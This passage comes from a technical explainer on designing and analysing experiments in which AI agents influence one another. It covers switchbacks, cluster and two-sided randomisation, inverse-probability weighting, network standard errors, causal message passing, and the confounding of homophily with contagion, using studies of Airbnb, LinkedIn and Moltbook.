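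Discarding the first two hours of each block recovers the −3 but loses half the data. With 12-hour blocks, this would lose only a sixth, but a two-week experiment would then contain 28 blocks instead of 84. Longer blocks also make it more important to balance day and night between the versions. The blocks are the units of analysis, and adjacent ones may have similar results for reasons unrelated to the upgrade.

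Some effects last longer than any practical block. An agent that stores a false claim in its notes may keep repeating it long after the evaluator switches versions. Restoring the agent's memory at each switch would remove this carryover, and the experiment would then amount to running copies of the population one after another. That is reasonable in a test environment, but with real users it would delete their work.

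Holtz and colleagues consider switchbacks a poor fit for the home-rental site Airbnb, because guests often return over days or weeks before they book. Su and Yan (2026), in *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces*, reject them for similar reasons at LinkedIn, where people who post content adapt gradually to the response they receive. Switchbacks are better suited to agents that keep no memory between tasks.

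### Markets with two sides

Some populations have two kinds of member, such as buyers and sellers, and treating one side changes results on the other. Su and Yan describe a change to LinkedIn's feed that affects viewers, where the aim is to measure how creators respond. If LinkedIn randomised viewers individually, about half of every creator's audience would be treated, so comparing creators would show no effect, whatever the true effect was.

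They assign creators to two sides at random, then put each viewer on the side whose creators that viewer interacts with most. Some leakage remains, measured as the share of creators' connections to viewers on the opposite side, weighted by how often each viewer interacted with them. In one network of about 2.2 million creators, leakage was 30%. Dropping every creator with more than 20% leakage removed 85% of creators but reduced overall leakage only to 28.7%, because the dropped creators' viewers stayed on the same side. Dropping the creators with the most leakage a few at a time, and reassigning viewers after each round, reduced leakage to 17.5% and kept 83% of creators.

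Even at 17.5% leakage, assuming it is the same on both sides, the treated share of creators' audiences differs by 65 percentage points instead of 100, so a simple comparison would still understate an effect proportional to that share. Su and Yan also group creators who share many viewers. In LinkedIn's job market, where job posters take the place of creators, this reduced leakage from 15.3% to 6.7%. Leakage was about 16% in a later live experiment, and they attribute the higher figure to differences in how they built the network. Both methods remove some of the most connected creators, so the remaining sample doesn't represent everyone.

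Two-sided randomisation, which Holtz and colleagues credit to Johari and colleagues, randomly assigns buyers and sellers to treatment or control groups separately. A pair gets the treatment only if both its members are in the treatment group, so if half of each side is, a quarter of pairs get it. If treatment-group buyers purchase less from control-group sellers than control-group buyers do, the treatment is probably drawing business away from those sellers. An evaluator could test a new negotiation protocol this way, because a protocol applies to a pair of agents. The design doesn't suit a new model version, which affects all of an agent's dealings.

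When products compete, an ordinary experiment can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose each product costs 6 to supply, and at a price of 10 it sells 100 units for a profit of 400. If every product were priced at 11, each would sell 90 units for a profit of 450. If a random half were priced at 11 and the rest stayed at 10, some customers would switch to the cheaper products. The expensive products might then sell 70 units each for a profit of 350, and the cheaper ones 115 units for 460. The higher price would appear to reduce profit by 110 per product, although raising every price would increase it by 50. *Price Experimentation and Interference* (2023) shows that standard designs can give the wrong sign for the effect on profit.

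### Measuring the bias on Airbnb

Holtz and colleagues measured this kind of bias by running two designs at once on Airbnb, as Saveski and colleagues had done at LinkedIn. The experiment ran from 16 to 21 March 2019 and covered 2.6 million listings. Treated listings had higher guest fees than usual and control listings had lower ones. The researchers grouped listings that people tended to view in the same search session into clusters of at most 1,000. In a randomly chosen quarter of the clusters, they randomised fees listing by listing. In the rest, every listing in a cluster got the same fee.

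Individual randomisation gave an effect of −0.345 bookings per listing, and cluster randomisation gave −0.277. The difference was −0.068 (standard error 0.018), so interference accounted for 19.76% of the individual estimate (95% interval roughly 11% to 29%). Guests who saw both kinds of listing side by side probably switched to those with lower fees, which made the fee increase look more harmful than it would be if it applied everywhere.

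Hosts watching their competitors probably contributed little. In the month before the experiment, only 21.3% of hosts had looked at another listing's page in their own area.

The 19.76% is a lower bound on the bias if clustering removed some of the interference and added none. Guests could still compare listings from different clusters, so the −0.277 probably also overstates the harm. The estimated bias was 25.9% in areas where the clusters better matched guests' browsing and 15.0% elsewhere, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

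The cluster-randomised part needed three times as many listings as the other part to produce an estimate with almost the same standard error. An evaluator with 1,000 agents couldn't detect a bias of this size with the same method.

### Raising the treated share in stages

Companies often release a new version to a few users first and then to more. If the evaluator chooses at random who gets it at each stage, the rollout can also serve as an experiment that varies the treated share. In the example without message effects, average output would fall from 10 jobs to 9.4 at a share of 20%, 8.8 at 40%, 7.6 at 80% and 7 at 100%. At every stage before the last, upgraded agents would still complete 2 more jobs than the others, so an operator who watched only that gap would continue the rollout even as average output fell.

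The weakness of this design is that other conditions can change while the share rises. If the work became easier over the same weeks and added 3 jobs per agent by the end, average output would finish at 10 and the evaluator would miss the harm. Keeping a few agents on the old version doesn't solve this, because the same congestion affects them. If the population has separate groups, the evaluator can start their rollouts on different dates in a random order and compare groups at different stages on the same day.

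Rollout steps should be small where a sudden change is plausible. If a collapse would begin at 60%, a rollout that went straight from 40% to 80% would skip that level, and the operator would learn of the collapse only after it had affected everyone.

### A rollout checked against whole-population runs

In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, Shirani and Bayati (2025) ran a staged rollout and whole-population copies on the same simulated society. They modelled the simulation on the Facebook voting experiment that Bond and colleagues published in 2012. About 20,000 agents had profiles from US census data and positions in a real Twitter network, and each ran on one of three sizes of the now old GPT-4.1. In each round, active agents read up to five posts, could like or answer them, and rated how likely they were to vote. On election day, each agent decided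 whether to vote.

One message urged agents to vote. A "social" message also gave the number of users who intended to vote and named up to six of them whom the agent followed. For each message, every agent received it in one copy of the population, while in another copy 20%, then 40%, then 80% of agents received it over three blocks of ten rounds. A fifth copy had no message. Shirani and Bayati repeated the whole set five times, using more than 600,000 model calls each time.

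When everyone received the social message, turnout rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points over the copy with no message. Comparing treated with untreated agents in the rollout gave an estimate of only 3.9 points. Shirani and Bayati attribute the 1.7-point difference to spillover, since untreated agents could also read posts by treated ones. The message that only urged agents to vote raised turnout by 1.2 points in the whole-population comparison, but its effect in the rollout was not significant in three of the five repetitions. Only about 4,000 agents were still untreated by then, so the rollout was unlikely to detect such a small effect.

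The 1.7 points may not all be spillover. Agents in the fully treated copy could see the message for 30 rounds. Treated agents in the rollout could see it for 17.5 rounds on average, and half of them only for the last ten. The social message's effect on voting intentions grew from about 1.5 to 4 points over the campaign, so shorter exposure alone could have lowered the rollout's estimate. Another copy with 80% of agents treated from the start would have separated the effect of spillover from that of exposure time.

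Spillover was also smaller relative to the direct effect in the simulation than in the original experiment. Bond and colleagues attributed about 280,000 extra votes to spillover and 60,000 to the message's direct effect, a ratio of 4.7 to 1, while the simulation's ratio was about 0.4 to 1. Shirani and Bayati suggest this is because their agents never meet offline. The simulation is therefore a poor guide to how strongly people influence one another, but it shows how whole-population runs can check a design that needs fewer resources.

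### Choosing a design

The choice depends mainly on whether the evaluator can copy the population, whether it contains separable groups, and how quickly effects fade.

| Situation | Design | Independent units |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator can copy the population | Whole copies at several treated shares | Copies |
| Groups have no contact and share no resource | Two-stage design | Groups |
| Groups have some contact but share no resource | Graph cluster randomisation | Clusters |
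| Everything is connected, but effects fade within hours | Switchback | Blocks of time |
| The treatment applies to pairs from two sides | Two-sided randomisation | Members of each side |
| None of these applies | Staged rollout in small steps | One population, followed over time |

Testing one upgrade may take more than one experimental design. If the evaluator can't copy the 1,000 agents, a switchback works for measuring the number of jobs completed, because the queue recovers within two hours of a switch. Agents remember the false claim after a switch, so clusters based on the message network are better for measuring its spread, as long as it spreads mainly through messages.

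When two designs seem feasible, Holtz and colleagues suggest trying both in simulated experiments first. Even a rough copy of the population is useful for this, because the evaluator can upgrade every agent in the copy to find the total effect, then see which design's estimate comes closest to it.

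## Estimating effects when exposure depends on network position

An evaluator who upgrades agents at random can give every agent the same chance of getting the new version. But an agent with many contacts is more likely to have an upgraded contact than an agent with few. Comparing agents that have upgraded contacts with agents that have none therefore also compares well-connected agents with poorly connected ones.

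In the population from the crawling example, 900 agents have 2 contacts and repeat the false claim 10% of the time, while 100 agents have 20 contacts and repeat it 40% of the time. Suppose upgrades have no effect on these rates and each agent has a 10% chance of an upgrade. Then 81% of the agents with 2 contacts have no upgraded contact, compared with 12% of the agents with 20. On average, agents without an upgraded contact repeat the claim 10.5% of the time, and agents with at least one repeat it 20.2% of the time. Upgrading an agent therefore appears to nearly double the rate among its contacts, even though it has no effect on them.

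### Weighting by the probability of exposure

The evaluator can correct this because the experiment's design determines how likely each agent was to have an upgraded contact:

1. Use an exposure mapping to define a few conditions, such as "on the old version with at least one upgraded contact".
2. Calculate π_i(d), the probability that agent i ends up in condition d.
3. Run the experiment, note the condition D_i that each agent was actually in, and divide its outcome Y_i by the probability of that condition.

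When each agent is upgraded independently with probability p, the exposure probabilities have simple formulas. An agent with k contacts stays on the old version and has no upgraded contacts with probability (1 − p)^(k+1). Other designs are harder. For example, there are about 10^299 ways to choose exactly 500 agents out of 1,000, which is too many to list.

Aronow and Samii simulate the assignment instead. If agent i lands in condition d in X of R simulated assignments, they estimate the probability π_i(d) as (X + 1)/(R + 1). When the smallest probability is 0.0005, about 10,600 simulated assignments keep the resulting bias below 0.5%. This takes little compute because the simulation needs only the network and a random number generator, without running any agents.

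The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the population's average outcome under condition d is

(1/N) Σ 1[D_i = d] Y_i / π_i(d)

where 1[D_i = d] equals 1 if agent i was in condition d and 0 otherwise. This is the method that corrected the crawl of a network, with the probability of exposure in place of the probability of inclusion. The normalised version, called the Hájek estimator, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

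Σ 1[D_i = d] Y_i / π_i(d) ÷ Σ 1[D_i = d] / π_i(d)

The estimated effect of one condition compared with another is the difference between their estimated averages. In the example with the false claim, weighting brings both averages to 13%, apart from chance variation, so the spurious effect disappears.

### Four agents in a line

Take four agents connected in a line, A–B–C–D, of which the evaluator upgrades two at random. There are six equally likely assignments: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Counting the condition each one produces gives these probabilities:

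| Condition | A and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded, with an upgraded neighbour | 1/6 | 2/6 |
| Upgraded, with no upgraded neighbour | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Old version, with an upgraded neighbour | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| Old version, with no upgraded neighbour | 1/6 | 0 |

A is on the old version with no upgraded neighbour only when the evaluator upgrades C and D. B is never in that condition, because the evaluator has two upgrades to give and D is the only agent other than B and its neighbours, A and C. The evaluator can't use weighting to estimate an outcome that the design never produces. The evaluator can therefore estimate the effect of an upgraded neighbour on agents with the old version only for A and D, and should report it as an effect on those two agents.

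If the evaluator upgraded one agent instead of two, B would be in the missing condition a quarter of the time, but no upgraded agent would have an upgraded neighbour.

To see why weighting is needed, suppose that A and D always complete 10 jobs and B and C always complete 6, whichever versions the agents run. Averaged over the six assignments without weighting, upgraded agents complete 7.3 jobs when they have an upgraded neighbour and 8.7 when they don't, a false effect of −1.3. This happens because A and D, at the ends of the line, complete more jobs and are more likely than B and C to be upgraded without an upgraded neighbour.

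The Horvitz–Thompson estimates average exactly 8 in both conditions, but individual estimates vary widely. If the evaluator picks A and B, the estimate for upgraded agents with an upgraded neighbour is (6 × 10 + 3 × 6)/4 = 19.5 jobs, although no agent ever completes more than 10. In three of the six assignments no agent is in that condition, and the estimate is zero. The Hájek estimate for A and B is (6 × 10 + 3 × 6)/9 = 8.7, which is much closer to 8. However, the Hájek estimator is slightly biased, and on average it leaves a false effect of −0.4, a third of the unweighted one.

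### Choosing an estimator

For a single large population, the Hájek estimator is usually better because its estimates vary less and its bias shrinks as the population grows. Horvitz–Thompson is better when averaging over many small runs, since its errors cancel out while the Hájek bias remains.

Horvitz–Thompson estimates also vary less if the evaluator subtracts a prediction of each agent's outcome, such as its output in the week before the experiment, and then adds back the average prediction. In the line of four, perfect predictions would make every estimate exactly 8. Aronow and Samii point out that this adjustment keeps the estimate unbiased as long as the predictions don't depend on the assignment.

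They compared the estimators on real friendship networks from 144 American school classes, with an average of 626 students each. In each of 500 simulated experiments, a tenth of students received a treatment. The outcome was the number of after-school activities a student joined, and having a treated friend raised it by a quarter, or roughly half an activity on average. The table shows how well each method estimated that effect for untreated students.

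| Method | Bias | Standard deviation of estimates | How often the 95% interval contained the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted difference | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0% |
| Regression that adjusts for number of friends | −0.02 | 0.03 | 84% |
| Horvitz–Thompson | 0.00 | 0.04 | 96% |
| Hájek | 0.00 | 0.03 | 97% |

The unweighted difference was nearly twice the true effect, and its small standard deviation made it look precise. Adjusting for the number of friends removed most of the bias in this case. The adjustment worked less well for students who were treated and also had a treated friend, and the interval for them contained the true effect only 66% of the time. The treatment increased each student's activities in proportion to their existing level, so its effect varied between students, and ordinary regression averages such effects with the wrong weights.

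Very small probabilities cause trouble for any weighted method. One student had 39 friends and a 0.00067 chance of being treated while none of them were. If that happened, the student would count as about 1,500 people. Cluster designs reduce this problem by making extreme exposures more likely.

### Standard errors within one network

Weighting corrects the estimated average but not its error bar, because agents' exposures aren't independent. If two agents share a contact, both gain an upgraded contact when it gets the new version. The design effect for separate runs doesn't help here because there is only one run.

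A dependency graph links any two agents whose exposures aren't independent. If the evaluator tosses a separate coin for each agent, and only immediate contacts matter, agents three or more steps apart have independent exposures. An agent with four contacts, each of which also has four, is then linked to at most 16 others. Aronow and Samii prove that ordinary confidence intervals work in large populations if the number of links per agent stays bounded as the population grows. The shared queue violates this condition because upgrading one agent changes the exposure of all the others.

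Even with few links, researchers can't estimate the exact variance from the data, because it depends on products of pairs of outcomes. In the line of four, A and B can each be upgraded without an upgraded neighbour, but never in the same assignment, so nobody can observe both outcomes. For each such pair, Aronow and Samii replace the unknown product of y_i and y_j with (y_i² + y_j²)/2. This is at least as large as the product, whatever its sign, and researchers can estimate it from the experiment. The variance estimate is therefore, on average, at least as large as the true variance.

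This caution can make intervals much too wide. In the school simulation, the average Horvitz–Thompson standard error for the combined effect of being treated and having a treated friend was 0.28, while the standard deviation of the estimates was only 0.13. An evaluator would need roughly four times as much data to narrow the interval to the width it should have had.

Aronow and Samii's intervals also assume that the exposure mapping is right. Leung needs only the weaker assumption that influence fades with distance. If the versions of all agents more than s steps from agent i are redrawn, the expected change in agent i's outcome must shrink towards zero as s grows, fast enough to offset the growing number of agents at each distance.

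Let Z_i be agent i's weighted contribution to the estimated effect τ̂, so that τ̂ is the average of the Z_i. Leung's variance estimate adds up products for all pairs of agents within b steps of each other:

(1/N²) Σ_i Σ_j (Z_i − τ̂)(Z_j − τ̂) × 1[distance between i and j ≤ b]

Miller's clustered standard errors have the same form, but sum the products over pairs in the same group. Setting b to 0 gives the ordinary formula for independent observations. If exposure depends on immediate contacts, Leung recommends a b of at least 2, and a larger b in networks where typical paths are long. *Causal inference in network experiments* (2023) extends the approach to the Hájek estimator.

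Leung tested the formula on simulated networks modelled on school friendships, with strong influence between friends. Intervals meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time did so only 52–73% of the time when they ignored the network, compared with 92–95% when they were calculated with the network formula.

The choice of b can affect whether a result is statistically significant. Leung reanalysed data from five schools in an anti-conflict programme, where students with a friend in the programme were 4.1 percentage points more likely to wear its wristband. The standard error was 1.7 points with b at 0, 2.1 at the recommended value of 2, and 1.7 at 3. Leung calls the effect insignificant at the recommended value, although the ratio of the estimate to its standard error is 1.99 (4.07/2.05), just above the usual threshold of 1.96. It is safer to call such a result borderline and, as Leung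 advises, to report results for several values of b.

A large b can also make the standard error too small. If b covers the whole network, the sum includes every pair, the deviations cancel, and the standard error is zero. This would happen at b = 2 in any network with a hub connected to everyone, and at b = 1 for agents that all share a queue.

All these standard errors reflect only the uncertainty from randomly choosing which agents to upgrade. Measuring how much results vary between runs still takes repeated runs.

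### When the recorded network is wrong

The methods described so far need a list of who can affect whom, and an evaluator's list may be incomplete. Xu and Forastiere separate two mistakes. An analyst can leave out some of the units that matter, summarise the units' treatments in the wrong way, or do both.

Missing contacts in the log can hide most of an effect. Suppose having at least one upgraded contact adds 1 job a day, half the agents are upgraded, and each agent has four contacts, of which the log records only two. Agents with an upgraded contact on record all get the extra job. But three-quarters of the other agents have an upgraded contact that the log missed, so that group gains 0.75 jobs on average. The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups, which is 0.25 jobs instead of 1.

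A sensitivity analysis turns this around by asking what the true effect would be under different assumptions about the missing contacts. If the estimate is 0.25 jobs:

| Contacts missing from each agent's record | Share of the effect that the comparison detects | Implied true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.25 jobs |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 jobs |
| 2 | 25% | 1 job |
| 3 | 12.5% | 2 jobs |

If an effect of 0.5 jobs would change the decision about the upgrade, the evaluator needs to know whether the log could be missing even one contact per agent, which is more useful to know than whether the network is "accurate".

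Another approach is to report a range that must contain the effect. The simplest range needs no model. In the line of four, suppose that A and D repeat the false claim 10% of the time when neither they nor their neighbours are upgraded. B and C are never in that condition, but their rates must lie between 0% and 100%, so the average for all four agents lies between 5% and 55%. Such ranges are often too wide to be useful, and narrowing them requires assumptions.

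*Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings* (2026) derives bounds for cases where the analyst knows the whole network but uses the wrong exposure mapping. Zhu, He and colleagues (2026) address missing connections in *Learning to Bound Spill-over Effect under Structural Uncertainty*. They train a neural network to generate complete versions of an incomplete neighbourhood, then search for the versions that give the largest and smallest spillover. Each generated neighbourhood must stay close to the recorded one and resemble those of "stable" nodes, whose records the analyst trusts. The model that predicts outcomes must also fit the observed data.

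Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether the stable nodes' records are complete, though a node's age and activity offer clues. They also report that the choice of stable nodes needn't be perfect. For AI agents, the risk is a gap that affects all the records in the same way. For example, if agents influence one another through shared files but the log covers only messages, even the oldest and busiest agents will have incomplete records, and the true effect may lie outside the bounds.

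### Estimating effects without a network

For the total effect of upgrading everyone, an evaluator may not need the network. Bhadra and Schweinberger describe a method by Yu and colleagues for cases where spillovers simply add up, so that each upgraded agent changes another agent's outcome by a fixed amount, whatever the rest are running. If every agent has the same chance p of an upgrade, the average outcome is then a straight line in p, and the total effect is

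(average outcome at share p − average outcome at share 0) / p

In the earlier example, average output is 10 jobs with no upgrades and 9.4 when 20% of agents have the new version. Dividing the difference by 0.2 gives the correct total effect, −0.6/0.2 = −3, and the evaluator does not need to know which agents affect which. But the division multiplies any error in the averages by five, and the method needs a reliable baseline for the population without upgrades.

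Causal message passing makes fuller use of how outcomes change over time. Shirani and Bayati (2023), in *Causal Message Passing for Experiments with Unknown and General Network Interference*, model each agent's next outcome as a weighted sum of "messages" from all agents. A message here is not a text that agents exchange but a function of the sender's current outcome and treatment. The weights are unknown, and the basic theory treats them as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution. In a large population the individual weights average out, leaving a simple rule for the average outcome ν:

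ν(next period) = δ + ξν + λp + γpν

where p is the share of treated agents and the four Greek letters are constants to estimate. For any fixed share, each period's average is therefore a straight-line function of the previous one.

Suppose congestion builds up over several hours, and the evaluator records average output every hour, expressed in jobs a day. The evaluator upgrades 20% of agents and later 50%:

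1. At 20%, output falls from 10 to 9.7, 9.55 and 9.48 in successive hours. A line fitted to these figures gives next hour = 4.7 + 0.5 × this hour.
2. At 50%, the same calculation gives next hour = 4.25 + 0.5 × this hour.
3. The slope hasn't changed, and the constant has fallen by 0.45 for an extra share of 0.3, or 1.5 for a full rollout.
4. Extending the pattern gives constants of 5 at 0% and 3.5 at 100%. Output settles at 10 jobs in the first case and 7 in the second, so the total effect is −3.

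The fitted lines include the effect of congestion even without a record of the queue. The evaluator also doesn't have to wait for output to settle. The method depends on the averages still changing, because a series that has already levelled off gives almost no information about the slope.

The main risk is in the last step, which extends a pattern seen at 20% and 50% to 100% and so would miss a collapse at 60%. Shirani and Bayati also assume that the average strength of interaction stays constant over time, although their method held up in simulations with seasonal trends. Their confidence intervals, which they call a heuristic, come from refitting the model to random subsets of units, so the intervals also leave out variation between runs.

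There is some evidence from outside simulations that causal message passing works. Tan, Shirani and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments*, applied it to two field experiments with about 7,000 and 4,000 units. Its estimates of the effect on the main measure matched those of a network-aware method in direction and significance, even though it did not use the network. This is encouraging, but the comparison was with another estimate rather than a known total effect, and the same research group helped develop both methods.

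### Humans and AI agents that nobody can tell apart

On many platforms, some accounts belong to people and others to AI agents, and the operator can't be sure which are which. In March 2026, Overman and colleagues extended causal message passing to this case. They estimate the total effect on humans, which is the difference in humans' average outcome between treating every account, including AI agents, and treating none.

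The method requires an estimate of the probability that each account belongs to a human, for instance from a classifier. Individual accounts' types can remain uncertain, because the average outcome of a large group depends only on the group's average probability. Suppose a treatment changes the average outcome by 0.32 in a group that is 80% human and by −0.22 in a group that is 20% human. If h is the effect on humans and a is the effect on AI agents, then 0.8h + 0.2a = 0.32 and 0.2h + 0.8a = −0.22. The only solution is h = 0.5 and a = −0.4.

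The full method sorts accounts into bands by their probability of being human, then splits each band by how many rounds of treatment its accounts received. It fits one equation to all the groups' averages over time and uses it to project the outcomes of an all-human group.

Overman and colleagues tested this on a simulated dating site with 100 "humans" and 100 bots, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Prompts made the humans optimistic and the bots cynical. In each round, a user saw four discussion threads and could like, answer or skip each one, and the outcome was the number not skipped. The treatment replaced one thread with a couple's success story. After four rounds without treatment, 20% of users got the story for four rounds, then 50%, then 80%. To find the true effect, the researchers compared two copies of the same population, one with everyone treated and one with no one treated. They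 repeated all this ten times.

The story raised engagement by 0.505 threads among humans and lowered it by 0.418 among bots, so the average over all users was only 0.043. These were the estimates:

| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| New method, with three settings of the classifier | 0.605, 0.475 and 0.389 |
| Earlier causal message passing | 0.022 |
| Treated minus untreated users | −0.022 |
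| Treated minus untreated users, likely humans only | −0.028 |

Overman and colleagues conclude that standard estimators miss the human effect entirely. That is true, but the methods fail for different reasons. Earlier causal message passing misses it because it estimates the average effect over all users rather than the human effect, and it came fairly close to that average of 0.043.

The near-zero result in the last row is more surprising, because restricting the comparison to likely humans removes nearly all the bots, so opposite reactions from humans and bots can't explain it. Treated humans apparently engaged no more than untreated humans in the same round. Most of the 0.505 must then have come from other users' replies or from earlier rounds, since each user's mood carried over from one round to the next. A comparison within a round can't detect either source, even if the evaluator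 knows exactly who is human.

The new method's equation lets humans and bots respond differently to their own treatment but uses the same spillover effect for both. Its estimate of the total effect can still be accurate, because each group's treated share rose along with everyone else's. But an evaluator shouldn't use the equation to divide the human effect into direct and spillover parts.

The quality of the probabilities matters more than the main result of Overman and colleagues suggests. Their best classifier produced the largest average error, 0.116, compared with 0.037 for the middle one and 0.101 for the worst, although they write that accuracy declines gradually as the classifier gets worse. They attribute this pattern to a trade-off in which a sharper classifier leaves less variety between groups. Another possible reason is that the scores weren't true probabilities. With the worst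 classifier, a user who scored 0.7 was human about 97% of the time, not 70%. That error pushes the estimate up, so the middle classifier's good result may be partly due to errors that cancelled out.

Miscalibrated scores can make the estimated effects very inaccurate. If the two groups in the earlier calculation were really 60% and 40% human instead of 80% and 20%, the treatment would change their outcomes by 0.14 and −0.04. Solving the equations with the wrong percentages would give an effect on humans of 0.2 instead of the true 0.5, and we couldn't detect the mistake from the outcomes alone.

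A platform could check its scores by verifying a random sample of a few hundred accounts. Of those that score about 0.8, roughly 80% should turn out to be human. Li's analysis of posting times on Moltbook doesn't supply such scores, because it sorted accounts into categories without giving probabilities.

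## Inferring influence from logs without an experiment

An evaluator can't always run an experiment, and may have only the logs of a population in which nobody assigned anything at random. Suppose the logs show that agents are twice as likely to repeat the false claim if a contact repeated it the day before. This looks like contagion, in which one agent's behaviour changes another's. But connected agents can also behave alike for other reasons:

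- Homophily: Agents that are already similar are more likely to connect. Agents told to look for investment tips may meet in the same forum, and each would have repeated a financial rumour anyway.
- Shared environment: Connected agents may read the same company files or news site.
- Shared model: Connected agents may run on one model and share its weaknesses.

Blocking messages would have no effect in these three cases. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes homophily and shared environments as nearly ubiquitous in social networks.

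An AI agent's model may determine both whom it meets and how it behaves. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen agents for a week on Moltbook, four of which differed only in their model. The agent on GPT 5.4 averaged 96 words per post or comment and used one community, while the agent on Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 216 words and used five. Each model had only one agent, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Changing only the file that described an agent's personality had a larger effect, with average lengths ranging from 9 to 261 words.

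### How a shared model can look contagious

Suppose 500 of the 1,000 agents run an old model, which repeats the false claim on a random 20% of days, and 500 run a new model that never does. Each agent has one contact, and 90% of agents have a contact on the same model as themselves. Agents repeat the claim only to their users, so no agent ever hears it from another. On a typical day, the logs would show:

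| | Agents | On the old model | Repeat the claim today | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact repeated it yesterday | 100 | 90 | 18 | 18% |
| Contact did not repeat it yesterday | 900 | 410 | 82 | 9.1% |

The difference in rates disappears only when the evaluator compares agents on the same model, where 18 out of 90 and 82 out of 410 are both 20%. Without that comparison, the claim appears to spread from contact to contact, and the order of events seems to confirm it. Adjusting for each agent's own behaviour the day before barely reduces the difference. Among agents that hadn't repeated the claim the day before, the rates are 17.6% and 8.0%.

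Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, prove that the problem is general. Because similar agents connect, a contact's past behaviour is evidence about the agent's hidden traits as well as its own, and those traits help predict what the agent will do next. The contact's behaviour therefore predicts the agent's behaviour even without contagion. Records of connections and behaviour can't show how much of the association comes from similarity and how much from contagion, even if all the relationships are assumed to be linear.

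Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler, who studied the apparent spread of obesity among friends, had proposed using one-sided friendships to test for influence. If Ann names Bob as a friend but Bob doesn't name Ann, Bob should influence Ann more than she influences him, while a new fast-food restaurant should affect both. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks with homophily and no influence. The difference between the two directions had the same sign in about 77% of them, instead of the expected half or so. The estimated influence was usually negative, so the simulation didn't imitate the spread of a habit, but it showed that asymmetry alone doesn't prove influence. Analysts of Moltbook might easily infer influence from asymmetry, because most connections there are one-way.

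Contagion can also make a trait that has no effect look like a cause. In another simulation by Shalizi and Thomas, members of a network started with random choices and then copied their neighbours, who were mostly of their own type. One choice became associated with one type, and the association later reversed, although type never affected anyone's choice. Similarly, if agents running on the same model mostly talk to each other, a rumour that happens to spread among them may look like a flaw in the model.

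### The reflection problem

Even if the evaluator knows which group each agent belongs to and that no hidden trait makes a group's members alike, they may be unable to tell whether the group's behaviour influences its members. The economist Charles Manski named this the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993).

Manski's 1991 working paper on the subject distinguishes an endogenous effect, in which an agent responds to what its group does, from an exogenous effect, in which it responds to what its group is like. Let y be an agent's rate of repeating the claim, and let z be 1 if it runs the old model and 0 otherwise. Write ȳ and z̄ for the group averages. With an endogenous effect of strength β,

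y = βȳ + γz

Averaging both sides over the group gives ȳ = γz̄/(1 − β). Substituting this back gives

y = γz + [βγ/(1 − β)] z̄

If β is 0.5 and γ is 10 percentage points, an agent's rate is 10z + 10z̄ percentage points. But the data would be identical if agents ignored how often others repeated the claim, but agents on the old model wrote vague summaries that confused everyone in the group.

The two explanations predict different results from patching the old model. In a group that runs entirely on that model, the rate is 20%. Suppose a patch halves the model's own tendency to repeat the claim but leaves its summaries vague. The rate falls to 10% if the effect is endogenous, because agents then hear the claim less often, and to 15% if it is exogenous.

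A cruder analysis regresses each agent's behaviour on the average of its own group. The slope is always 1, even if the groups differ only because they read different files. Manski warns that a researcher could mistake this result for perfect conformity.

Using the group's average from the day before helps only if influence takes a day and behaviour is still changing. Agent logs can provide some of the information Manski found missing from studies of people, such as whether an agent saw the behaviour that supposedly influenced it. Economists have since shown that a detailed record of who is connected to whom often separates the two effects, provided hidden traits don't determine the connections.

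### What logs from agent-only platforms show

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, analysed 290,251 Moltbook posts and 1.84 million comments from the site's launch to 8 February. They converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, to measure how similar two posts were. Whenever an agent commented on a post, they compared that post with about 20 of the agent's own posts from before the comment and 20 from after.

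After agents commented on a post, their own posts on average moved neither towards nor away from it, and the results were similar for random posts from the same day. Agents also moved no closer to the content of their own highest-scoring posts than they did in a test that shuffled the scores. Li, Li and Zhou describe this as interaction without influence.

Comparing an agent with itself removes the effect of anything constant about it, such as its model, so this null result comes closer to a causal finding than the other platform results. But the method could easily miss an agent repeating the false claim. If one of an agent's 20 later posts repeated it and had a similarity of 0.8 to the original instead of the agent's usual 0.2, the average would rise by only 0.03. Agents also chose when to comment. If they commented when their interest in a subject was highest, that interest may have faded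 afterwards and hidden some influence.

Homophily, where agents join communities they already resemble, may explain much of the similarity within Moltbook's communities. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied 377,018 posts in 42 communities over 18 weeks. Newcomers' first posts had an average similarity of 0.47 to the community they joined and 0.34 to a random other one, while agents active for at least ten weeks didn't grow more alike. This fits homophily better than contagion. However, a first post doesn't reliably show what an agent was like before contact, because a post in a cybersecurity forum will probably be about cybersecurity, and its author may already have read the forum.

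*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) used a classifier to label 2.9 million Moltbook posts and 1.5 million comments as negative, neutral or positive. Replies to negative content were negative 29.7% of the time, compared with 19.6% when the researchers shuffled the replies' labels. Because the most common reply was neutral, the paper concludes that the network mainly neutralises negativity.

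Their shuffle test casts doubt on that conclusion. Replies to negative content were neutral 53.4% of the time, almost the same as the 53.7% after shuffling. Positive replies were less common than after shuffling (17.0% against 26.7%), and negative replies were more common. Negativity may spread from a post to its replies, but agents prone to negativity may also choose negative posts, or everyone in a thread may be discussing bad news. Ben chaabane and colleagues acknowledge that reply links show association, not cause.

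They also found that the average sentiment of posts correlated at 0.55 with that of comments on the same day and at 0.54 with that of comments on the next day. They take this as a sign that sentiment doesn't spread much over time. But two slowly changing averages would have similar same-day and next-day correlations with or without delayed contagion.

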